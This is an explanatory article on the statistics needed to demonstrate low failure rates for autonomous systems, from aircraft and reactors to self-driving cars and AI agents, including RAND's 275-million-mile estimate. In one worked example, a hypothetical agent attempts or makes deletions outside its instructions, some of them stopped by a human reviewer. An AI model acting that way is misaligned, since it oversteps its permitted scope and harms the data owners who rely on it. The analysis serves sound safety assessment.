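# How much operating experience is needed to demonstrate low failure rates for autonomous systems

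## What has to be shown: failures, exposure and a target rate

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Self-driving cars are the best-documented example. A more recent example is AI agents, programs built on language models that run code, send messages or change files on someone's behalf. Before a regulator or company lets such a system work unsupervised, or widens what it may do, someone has to judge how often it will cause serious harm. The most direct evidence is the operating record of how much work the system has done and what went wrong. Engineers have studied such records for decades, mostly for aircraft, nuclear plants and railway signals, and the same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars and AI agents.

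Serious failures are rare in any system that people would consider using, so a record without them is hard to interpret. The system may be safe, or it may not have run long enough for a serious failure to occur.

Suppose two systems have each completed 1,000 runs without a failure, and outside observers don't know their failure rates. The weaker system fails on average once in 500 runs, and the stronger one once in 1,000,000. The weaker system has a 0.998 probability of completing any one run without a failure, so its probability of completing 1,000 in a row is 0.998^1,000, or about 13.5%. For the stronger system, the same calculation gives 99.9%. Although the failure rates differ by a factor of 2,000, the stronger system is only about seven times as likely to produce a clean record over 1,000 runs.

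### The quantities and the model

From here on, a *failure* is an event of a stated kind and severity that the system should not cause, such as a fatal crash or the irreversible deletion of a customer's data. *Exposure* is the amount of operation over which an assessor counts failures, measured in miles, hours, tasks or another unit. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, and the *target rate* is the highest rate the assessor will accept for a given severity. Aviation engineers use "failure" more narrowly, for a part that stops working as intended, and call the resulting danger to the aeroplane a "failure condition". The broader sense is more useful here because passengers and customers care about the harm, whichever component caused it.

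Nearly every calculation in the field starts from a constant-rate model. In it, each unit of exposure carries the same small chance of failure, whatever happened in the units before. If the exposure comes in separate runs, the number of failures follows what statisticians call a binomial distribution; if it comes as a continuous stretch of time or distance, the number follows a Poisson distribution. For rare failures the two agree almost exactly. With a failure rate of p per unit, the chance of seeing no failures in n units is

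P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The product pn is the expected number of failures. The weaker system above should have failed about twice in its 1,000 runs, so its chance of having no failures was about e^(−2), or 13.5%. Butler and Finelli derived the same formula at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for flight software that receives a steady stream of inputs.

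Software can be given a failure rate because nobody knows when the next input that triggers a fault will arrive, as Littlewood (2000) argued in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. This is true even though a program does not wear out and, if it fails on a certain input, will fail on that input every time until someone fixes it. Littlewood reproduced data on nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A program can contain many such faults and still run for a long time without failing.

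A failure rate therefore belongs to a system in a particular environment. If the program moves to users who send it different inputs, the rate changes even though the code has not. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) allow the constant-rate formulas only where future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones, and where the people keeping the record have caught every failure and raised no false alarms. Few real records meet those conditions in full. For now, the formulas give the best case, which is how much a record would demonstrate if nothing else were wrong with it.

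### What 95% confidence means

An assessor who wants a ceiling on the failure rate usually calculates an *upper confidence bound* from the operating record. For a record with no failures, the bound is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 334 (the rule of three, 3 divided by the number of runs, gives nearly the same figure). The assessor then reports, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 334.

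The 95% *confidence level* describes the method. If assessors applied the method to many systems, and the constant-rate model held for all of them, the calculated ceiling would fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It does not follow that this system, with this record, has a 95% chance of failing less often than once in 334 runs. Greenland and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list that inference among the common fallacies. The percentage refers to how often such intervals would be right over many studies, and any single reported interval either contains the true value or does not. Morey and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, trace the error to confusing what the assessor knows before seeing the data with what the assessor knows afterwards.

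Suppose 1,000 systems are submitted for approval, of which 990 fail on average once in 200 runs and ten fail once in a million. Each completes 1,000 runs. About seven of the bad systems will have clean records by luck, and so will practically all ten of the good ones. These 17 or so systems all receive the same 95% confidence ceiling of 1 in 334, which is too low for about 40% of them. Across all 1,000 systems, the ceiling is too low only for the roughly 40 bad systems that failed once or not at all. That is 4%, within the 5% error rate the method allows. But the error rate is much higher among systems with clean records, which are the ones that get approved.

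To estimate the probability that a particular system meets its target, the assessor needs a *prior*, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the operating record is taken into account. In the example, the prior is the 990-to-10 split. If the split had been 500 to 500, with the same runs and the same ceiling, fewer than 1% of the clean records would have come from bad systems. In practice the assessor doesn't know the split, and it is hard to say where a defensible prior might come from.

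Experienced people make this mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population that researchers had investigated, including highly educated people with long experience. Even Ladkin and Littlewood, in a guide written to stop engineers from misusing these formulas, explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. Unless a safety report also states a prior, readers should assume that "95% confident" describes the method.

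### Severity and the unit of exposure

Before calculating how much operating experience is needed, the assessor has to write down the claim. For example, it might be that an agent working in a particular company's code repositories irreversibly deletes data it was not asked to delete in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. The assessor chooses the severity of failure, the unit of exposure, the conditions and the target rate, and changing any of these can change the exposure needed by orders of magnitude.

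Failures first have to be classified by severity, because a single rate for all of them is nearly useless. If an agent errs once in 1,000 tasks, a manager needs to know whether the error is a badly formatted table or an emptied database. Aviation has the most developed scheme for this. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, divides failure conditions into five classes. Those with no safety effect have no probability limit. Minor conditions, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may occur up to about once in 1,000 flight hours. Major conditions, which significantly reduce safety margins, may occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours. Hazardous conditions, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, are limited to about once in 10 million hours. Catastrophic conditions, which kill several people and usually destroy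 the aeroplane, are limited to about once in a billion hours.

From the major class upwards, each step in severity lowers the permitted rate a hundredfold. An assessor using such a scheme must also judge each class by its own failure count. Ten thousand hours without a minor failure is fairly good evidence about the rate of minor failures, but almost no evidence about the rate of catastrophic ones, because even a badly designed aircraft might not suffer one in that time.

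Exposure is usually best measured in the unit that tracks a system's opportunities to fail. A reactor protection system, which shuts a nuclear plant down in an emergency, may sit idle for years. Its idle hours are little evidence of whether it will work, so engineers count demands, the occasions on which it has to act. According to Littlewood, the requirement for the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. A flight-control system runs continuously, so engineers count its hours.

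IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sets a failure target per demand for safety functions that have to act less than once a year on average, and a target per hour for those that act more often or continuously (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*). Converting between the two targets requires knowing how often demands occur. Lundteigen gives the example of a function that fails once in 200 demands. If a demand occurs once a year, the accident that the function should prevent will happen about once in 200 years. If a demand occurs once a week, it will happen about once every four years.

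The same target can also be a very different number when the units change. Butler and Finelli took a requirement common for flight software, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, and applied it to a program that receives ten inputs a second. Ten hours at that pace is 360,000 inputs, so the permitted chance of failure per input is about 2.8 in a million billion.

For AI agents the obvious unit is the task, but one task may be renaming a file and another a day's programming with thousands of commands. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something destructive with each command. A ten-command task then carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, and a 2,000-command task a risk of 1 in 500. An operator who tests the agent on tasks of the first length and then assigns it tasks of the second will see the failure rate per task rise two-hundredfold with no change in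 the agent. Counting commands would avoid this problem, but it would treat all commands as equally risky, which is misleading if most are harmless reads and only a few can delete anything.

### Where the target comes from

One common target is that the system should fail no more often than people who do the same work. For driving, the United States has good data on human performance. In *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated 16,750 road deaths for January to June 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles, which is about one death for every 98 million miles.

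However, this kind of benchmark changes over time and varies by place. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), the fatality rate was 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025, so a car that matched the 2021 average would have caused about a quarter more deaths per mile than the 2025 average. In the first quarter of 2026, the estimated rate was 0.47 in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi. If a company tests its cars in one state and compares them with the national average, they can look much safer or more dangerous than they are.

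Engineering standards supply targets where no human does comparable work. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, and a risk analysis determines which one a safety function must meet. Level 1, the least demanding, allows between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million. Each further level is ten times stricter, and level 4 ends at one in a billion hours. For functions that seldom act, the standard counts failures per demand instead. Level 1 then allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and level 4 between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Lundteigen notes that some industries exclude level 4 because they find it unrealistic to build and operate anything that reliable, while many railway signalling functions comply with it.

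An assessor can also set the target by dividing the total number of tolerable failures by the planned exposure. If a company expects its agents to perform 5 million tasks a year and can tolerate one irreversible deletion every four years, the target is 1 in 20 million tasks. Unlike a target based on a human benchmark, this one has to become ten times stricter when use grows tenfold, because the company still tolerates only one deletion every four years.

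The best-known target, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, came from a mixture of these approaches. The FAA traces it to the British aviation authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the design of the aircraft's systems accounted for 10% of these accidents. System-related accidents should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against that combined figure was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion hours.

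The limit of one per billion flight hours applies to a single failure condition, and the total for all such conditions may be a hundred times as high. If 1,000 planes of one type each fly 60,000 hours over their lives, they fly 60 million hours in total. One condition at its limit would be expected to cause 0.06 accidents in that time, so most likely none, while a hundred conditions at their limits would cause about six. Engineers use the limit to analyse designs, by calculating how separate faults might combine, and the FAA warns that it is not an accident-rate goal or expectation. The FAA accepts a calculated result within a factor of three of the limit, but does not accept the calculation on its own. The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe.

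These figures come in different units, so the table converts them to one scale. The conversion for road traffic assumes an average speed of 30 miles an hour, and the one for the reactor protection system assumes one demand a year.

| Target or benchmark | Original form | Rate per hour | One event in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 | per hour | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
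| US road deaths, first half of 2026 | 1.02 per 100 million miles | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 million hours |
| Sizewell B reactor protection | 1 in 1,000 demands | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.8 million hours |
| All catastrophic system failures of an aircraft | per flight hour | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | per hour | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |
| One catastrophic failure condition of an aircraft | per flight hour | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion hours |

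A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Ordinary human driving, at one death in some 3 million hours, would fall within level 2 of IEC 61508, so a self-driving car that only has to match human drivers faces a much easier target than a flight-control computer. The road death rate is about 300 times the rate allowed for a single catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft, and about three times the rate allowed for all of an aircraft's catastrophic system failures together. Even the second comparison is loose, because the road figure counts individual deaths from every cause, while the aircraft figure counts accidents that kill several people and have one kind of cause.

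### What counts as a failure

The gap between 300 and three comes entirely from what counts as a failure, and the same choice arises within a single operating record. Suppose an AI agent has completed 10,000 tasks and its log contains no permanent loss of data, but does contain two deletions that were reversed from a backup, 12 attempted deletions that a human reviewer stopped, and 60 deletions of temporary files that were outside the agent's instructions but that nobody missed. The ceiling on the agent's failure rate depends on which of these events the assessor counts.

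| Definition of failure | Count in 10,000 tasks | 95% upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| Data permanently lost | 0 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Data lost, even if later restored | 2 | 1 in 1,600 |
| The same, plus attempts that a reviewer stopped | 14 | 1 in 460 |
| Any deletion outside the instructions, attempted or completed | 74 | 1 in 110 |

The ceiling rises thirtyfold from top to bottom, whereas moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the ceiling for a failure-free record by about half. In Ladkin and Littlewood's tables, a system that needs 3,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence needs 4,600 for 99%. Debating the definition would usually be more useful than debating the confidence level, which people already argue about a good deal.

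All four definitions are valid, but they suit different decisions. An assessor can fairly leave out the 12 attempts that the reviewer stopped if the reviewer will stay in place, because those attempts did no harm. When the purpose is to decide whether to remove the reviewer, they are the most important entries in the log, because nobody would be there to stop similar attempts in future.

Whether an event counts as a failure can depend on which definition in a formal standard is used. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a chemical reactor with a safety function that opens a relief valve and starts emergency cooling when the temperature rises too far. A faulty sensor reports a temperature spike that never happened, and the safety function does not respond. The reactor was not overheating, so nobody was in danger. This counts as a failure under the definition of "safety integrity" in IEC 61508, because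 the function did not do its job, but not under the same standard's definition of "software safety integrity", which covers only dangerous modes of failure.

Even road deaths, which seem easiest to define as failures, need counting rules. NHTSA's census includes a crash if it involved a motor vehicle on a public trafficway and killed someone within 30 days. A longer window would raise the total, and so would including driveways and car parks. NHTSA estimated 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) reported 18,460, about 10% more. The census also includes crashes regardless of fault, so a developer who counts only the crashes that its own car caused leaves out a kind of crash that the national rate includes.

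The assessor should settle on the definition before looking at the record, since anyone who has seen the log above can choose the row that gives the desired answer. The definition must also specify how failures will be detected. If people notice only half of an agent's wrongful deletions, its true failure rate is twice the recorded one, and further operation will not correct the error. Some deletions are discovered only when somebody looks for the file months later, so the count needs a waiting period, like the 30 days used in counting road deaths.

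## The experience needed when no failures have been seen

Once an assessor has defined a failure and chosen a target rate, the constant-rate model gives the exposure needed to demonstrate that rate. The calculation is simplest for a record with no failures.

### From a target rate to a number of clean runs

The record has to be long enough that a system failing at the target rate, p, would very probably have failed at least once. For a confidence level C, its chance of completing n clean runs, (1 − p)ⁿ, must be no more than 1 − C. Setting the two equal gives the shortest record that will do:

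(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking natural logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

Since ln 0.05 is about −3.0 and ln 0.01 is about −4.6, the assessor needs about 3.0/p failure-free runs for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%. For a target failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the exact formula gives 2,995 and 4,603 runs, and the approximation gives 3,000 and 4,600.

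The 3 is the average number of failures that a system with exactly the target rate would have over a record of that length. A system that fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so 1,000 clean runs are not enough to establish that rate. The chance falls to 5% only at about 3,000 runs.

Solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure probability after n trials without a failure, which is about 3/n at 95% confidence and is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. After 300 operations without a complication, a surgeon can say with 95% confidence only that the risk of one is at most 1 in 100. They limit the rule to series of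 more than 30 cases. For 30 cases the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%, while for ten cases the figures are 26% and 30%, so the rule is conservative.

A system that only just meets its target has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires it to operate without a failure. If its true failure rate is half the target, the chance is 22%, and if the rate is a tenth of the target, 74%. To have a 95% chance of passing, the system needs a true failure rate of about 1/58 of the target. Developers who can't count on such a margin should plan for some failures.

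### Records that contain failures

A record with a failure in it can still demonstrate the target, but it has to be longer. The ceiling on the failure rate is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. If x is the expected number of failures at that rate, the chance of seeing none or one is e^(−x)(1 + x). This equals 5% when x is 4.74, so the ceiling after one failure in n units is 4.74/n. For k failures, the numerator is half the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom. The values below come from *Statistics* (2026), a Particle Data Group reference chapter for physicists, who often interpret very small counts.

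| Failures in the record | 95% upper confidence bound | Runs needed for a target of 1 in 1,000 | Recorded rate as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4,740 | 21% |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6,300 | 32% |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 7,750 | 39% |
| 10 | 16.96/n | 16,960 | 59% |

One failure lengthens the required record by 58%. A second failure adds another 1,560 runs, and a third adds 1,450. The recorded failure rate must be well below the target, but the gap narrows as failures accumulate because chance has a smaller relative effect on larger counts.

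The ceiling is a poor way to rank systems because it depends so heavily on the length of the record. Suppose a new AI agent has completed 300 tasks without a failure, while an established one has failed twice in 30,000. Their ceilings are 1 in 100 and about 1 in 4,800. The new agent may well be better, but its ceiling is higher because it has completed far fewer tasks. The same problem arises in medicine, where regulatory guidance calls for the rule of three when a side effect did not appear in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is.

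*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding ceilings together also overstates the total risk, because each ceiling is already pessimistic. If an agent has had none of ten kinds of failure in 3,000 tasks, each kind has a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, and adding them gives 1 in 100 for all ten. The correct ceiling for the total is still 1 in 1,000, because the total number of failures is also zero.

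### Starting again after a failure

Engineers usually stop a test when the system fails, fix the fault and begin again. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, examined this practice after one of them took part in discussions about the protection software of a nuclear reactor. The plant's owner had offered to demonstrate, with 99% confidence, that the software failed on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. It would run 5,000 simulated demands, slightly more than the 4,603 needed. If the software failed, the owner would have to fix the fault, and one proposal was to then repeat the whole test on the repaired version.

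Starting again gives the owner no credit for the clean demands before the failure, but it also discards the failure itself, which is evidence that the software may be poor. If the assessor instead keeps the whole record and assumes that the fix made no difference, the total required rises from 4,603 demands to 6,636. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, the software would then need about 5,600 more clean demands, compared with 4,603 if the test started again. Starting again is stricter only if the failure comes after about demand 2,033.

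A developer who can keep restarting the test will also eventually pass it with any system. Suppose an agent fails once in 750 tasks, and its developer has to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 by completing 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure. The agent has less than a 2% chance of passing on any one attempt, but an even chance of passing at least once in 38 attempts. Because most attempts end early, 38 attempts would take only about 28,000 tasks.

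Littlewood and Wright assume that a fix achieved nothing, since nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. Faults' contributions differ by several orders of magnitude, and some faults hardly matter. Littlewood and Wright concede that even their rule is not fully cautious, because a repair can introduce a new and worse fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) repeats the advice to keep counting the failure after a fix.

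They also argue that a ceiling on the rate answers the wrong question. An operator mostly wants to know how likely the system is to get through the next year without a failure, and that calculation needs a prior. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked it out for an observer who begins with no knowledge of the failure rate. After N clean hours, the chance that the next m hours will also be clean is

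N / (N + m)

So the system has a 50% chance of running without failure for another period as long as its failure-free record. For a 95% chance, the record must be 19 times as long as the period ahead. After 4,603 demands handled without failure, the reactor software would have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly, but only about an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000.

These figures are a rough guide, because the formula treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, and *Statistics* notes that no reasonable person believes this. Stronger prior beliefs would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must more or less believe that figure before the test starts.

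The predictive form suits AI agents well. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) defines a model's reliability this way, as the chance that it will complete without failure a stated number of future tasks drawn from a particular pattern of use.

### Clean hours for each reliability level

Ladkin and Littlewood applied the zero-failure formula to the range of failure rates safety engineers work with. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) lists the results alongside the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, using the highest failure rate each level allows. The last column converts the hours at 95% confidence into years for one unit running continuously.

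| IEC 61508 level | Failure rate to demonstrate | Clean hours, 95% confidence | Clean hours, 99% confidence | Years for one unit, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |

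For functions that act only on demand, the requirement rises from 30 demands without a failure at level 1 to 30,000 at level 4. The same calculation produced the estimate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match human drivers' death rate.

Running many units at once shortens the calendar time a test takes. A company with 34 units in the field could finish the level 1 test in a year, and a product with tens of thousands of copies could reach level 4. Telephone switches are one complex product that built up such a record. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the Bell system's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But this kind of evidence becomes available only after thousands of customers rely on the product.

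### Butler and Finelli's million years

Flight software must meet a requirement about a hundred times stricter than the one in the last row of the table. The allowed chance of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour mission, or one failure in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that a single unit that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. The expected wait for the first failure is 114,000 years with ten units on test and 114 years with 10,000. Fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten.

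Even a test of that length would be weak. In an appendix, Butler and Finelli compare software that just meets the requirement with software that fails ten times as often. If the test ends at the first failure and is set to pass 95% of adequate systems, more than half of the bad ones will also pass. Cutting that share to about 1% means waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 units. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure formula requires about the same total operating time, 30 billion failure-free hours, or 3.4 million years across all units.

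They concluded that engineers must either relax the requirement or give up trying to demonstrate it by experiment, and they liked neither option.

### Why fixing bugs did not rescue the calculation

Testing and repair should make a program more reliable, and reliability growth models are meant to account for this improvement. They fit a trend to the times between successive failures recorded while engineers remove bugs, then extrapolate it to estimate the failure rate of the latest version. If the extrapolation were trustworthy at very low rates, engineers could demonstrate such a rate without running the final version for a million years.

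Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One of them, A1, failed on 98% of inputs after one bug fix, 11% after two, 0.26% after three and 0.077% after six. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these rates implies that each fix cuts the failure rate by about three quarters. If that trend continued, A1 would meet the flight requirement of about 2.8 failures per million billion inputs after 23 fixes.

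However, they would first have to find the 23rd bug, which by then would cause a failure only about once in 107 trillion inputs. At ten inputs a second, it would take 340,000 years on average to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The growth model shortened the test for A1 from 1.14 million years to a little under a third of that. It could not shorten the test much more, because the last bug that matters has a failure rate close to the target. Even this small reduction depends on the trend in six data points continuing for another 11 orders of magnitude beyond them.

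Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, a reliability growth model estimated the mean time to the next failure at 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054 units. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Large faults tend to cause failures early, so programmers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini still considered growth models accurate in many cases where the reliability target was modest.

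Redundancy has a similar problem. Engineers can have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong at once. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

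Testing whether versions fail independently takes as long as testing the system's reliability. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could run the system for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, their estimate of the joint failure rate would be more than 300 times too low.

### Systems that can be tested faster than they are used

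There is one kind of system for which even the flight requirement is within reach. The expected wait for a failure depends on the number of inputs that the software has to handle correctly in a mission and on the time needed to test each one:

expected test time = (test time per input × inputs per mission) / permitted chance of failure per mission

A system that receives few inputs has fewer chances to fail, so each input can carry a higher risk. If engineers can also run those inputs in quick succession, they avoid the long waits between inputs in real operation. Butler and Finelli calculated this effect for a ten-hour mission with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, assuming each input takes a tenth of a second to test.

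| Inputs received in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They did not think this would help much with flight control, because an aircraft needs ten or more inputs a second and designers can't lower that rate. Systems that take inputs less often also tend to do more computing on each one, so a tenth of a second per input is optimistic. Someone also has to work out whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it.

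Reactor protection fits the exception better. At one demand a year, 4,603 demands would take 4,603 years to occur naturally, but the plant's owner had a simulator that could generate them. By 2011, when *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* was published, computers had become cheap enough for very long simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini thought the main doubts about such tests would be whether the set-up was sound and could be trusted to detect wrong answers. The lowest failure rate that testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. They rejected a common reading of their 1993 paper, that testing can never support claims beyond about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

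AI agents can benefit from the same exception, because many copies can work through test tasks at once. Suppose the target is one irreversible deletion in 100,000 tasks, and each task takes ten minutes. The 300,000 clean tasks needed for 95% confidence would take 50,000 hours in total, which 1,000 copies could complete in about two days. A person who spent five minutes checking each result would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. An automatic checker would be much faster, but it would record every failure it missed as a clean run.

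## The RAND estimate and the cost of comparison with human drivers

The estimate of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from RAND, an American policy research institute. Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then, and developers were presenting their test mileage to Congress. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough to demonstrate safety. They answered three separate questions, with results ranging from 275 million miles to more than 200 billion, although people usually quote the result as "billions of miles".

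The benchmark throughout is US driving data for 2013. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles that year and 32,719 people died in crashes, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. There were also 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

### Putting a ceiling on the death rate

The smallest figure is the distance that cars must drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The zero-failure formula from the previous section gives 275 million miles at 95% confidence and 423 million at 99%. At 50% confidence, which car makers sometimes use for components, the distance is only 64 million miles, but a fleet that matched human drivers would have a 50% chance of driving that far without a death.

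To convert miles into years, the RAND report assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles an hour. That fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles. The report treats this assumption as generous, since Google had 55 cars and no known fleet had 100.

For injuries the same formula gives 3.9 million miles, and for crashes 1.6 million, or about a month of driving. A fleet could cover these distances fairly quickly, but it would have to do so without a single reported injury or crash. Google's cars had already been in 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles. Seven were too minor to require a report to the motor vehicle authority, leaving four, compared with the two or three reported crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Counts this small are very weak evidence of which is safer. Kalra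 and Paddock treated the failure-free distances as a theoretical minimum and then considered what happens when the cars do fail.

### Estimating the death rate to within 20%

An insurer might want to know the death rate itself, and not only that it lies below some ceiling. The precision of such an estimate depends on the number of deaths in the record. If a fleet has had x deaths, chance alone typically moves that count by about √x in either direction, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96√x each way. As a share of the count, that is 1.96/√x. Setting this equal to the desired precision, δ, gives

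x = (1.96 / δ)²

Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires data on 96 deaths. A fleet with a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles would drive about 8.8 billion miles before it had that many, which would take the 100 cars 400 years. Estimating the rate to within 5% would require data on over 1,500 deaths and 141 billion miles of driving.

The formula requires a fixed number of deaths, so a safer car has to drive further to reach it. A car with a fifth of the human death rate would need 44 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock observed that cars become harder to assess as they improve, which is true when the goal is to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Deciding whether a car is safer than a human driver does not require that precision.

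### Showing that the car is safer than human drivers

The comparison with human drivers needs an assumption about how much safer the car really is. Kalra and Paddock supposed that its true death rate was 20% below the human one, or 0.872 per 100 million miles. The car passes if its upper confidence bound falls below the human rate:

(x + 1.645√x) / n < H

Here H is the human death rate, and the multiplier is 1.645 because only the upper limit matters. If the car's true rate is λ, the distance at which it should just pass is

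n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

which comes to about 5 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car, on average, 43. The highest count that passes is also 43. A car that really is 20% safer will therefore pass or fail more or less by luck.

The chance that a test will confirm a real advantage is its *power*, and at 5 billion miles the power is 50%. A developer who wanted better odds would have to drive further. For 80% power, the formula needs a second multiplier, 0.842:

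n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

This gives 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the car about 99. The car passes with up to 106 deaths, so it can still pass if it causes a few more than expected. Confidence limits the risk of approving a car that is no safer than a person, while power limits the risk of holding back a car that would have saved lives, which Kalra and Paddock also considered a serious error.

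The table shows their results and includes a row for 50% power, calculated for injuries and crashes with the same formula. The times are for the fleet of 100 cars.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
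| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% below human drivers', 50% power | 5 billion (225 years) | 70 million (3.2 years) | 28 million (1.3 years) |
| Rate 20% below human drivers', 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

### Why a small advantage costs so much

If A is the car's advantage as a fraction, so that λ = (1 − A)H, the formula for 80% power becomes

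n = (1 − A)/A² × 6.19/H

Because A is squared in the denominator, small differences take far more miles to detect than large ones. As a fleet drives, the gap between its deaths and the number human drivers would have caused grows in proportion to the miles, while the random variation in its count grows only with their square root. Enough driving will therefore reveal any real difference. After 11.3 billion miles, a 20% advantage amounts to 25 fewer deaths, against random variation of about ten. A 5% advantage amounts to only six fewer deaths, against variation of about 11, and could not be distinguished from chance. Confirming it would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the 100 cars, which Kalra and Paddock called "almost ludicrous".

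As A, the gap between the car's failure rate and the human rate, approaches zero, the distance required to detect it grows without limit. However far it drives, a car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of passing the test, and that pass would be a false positive.

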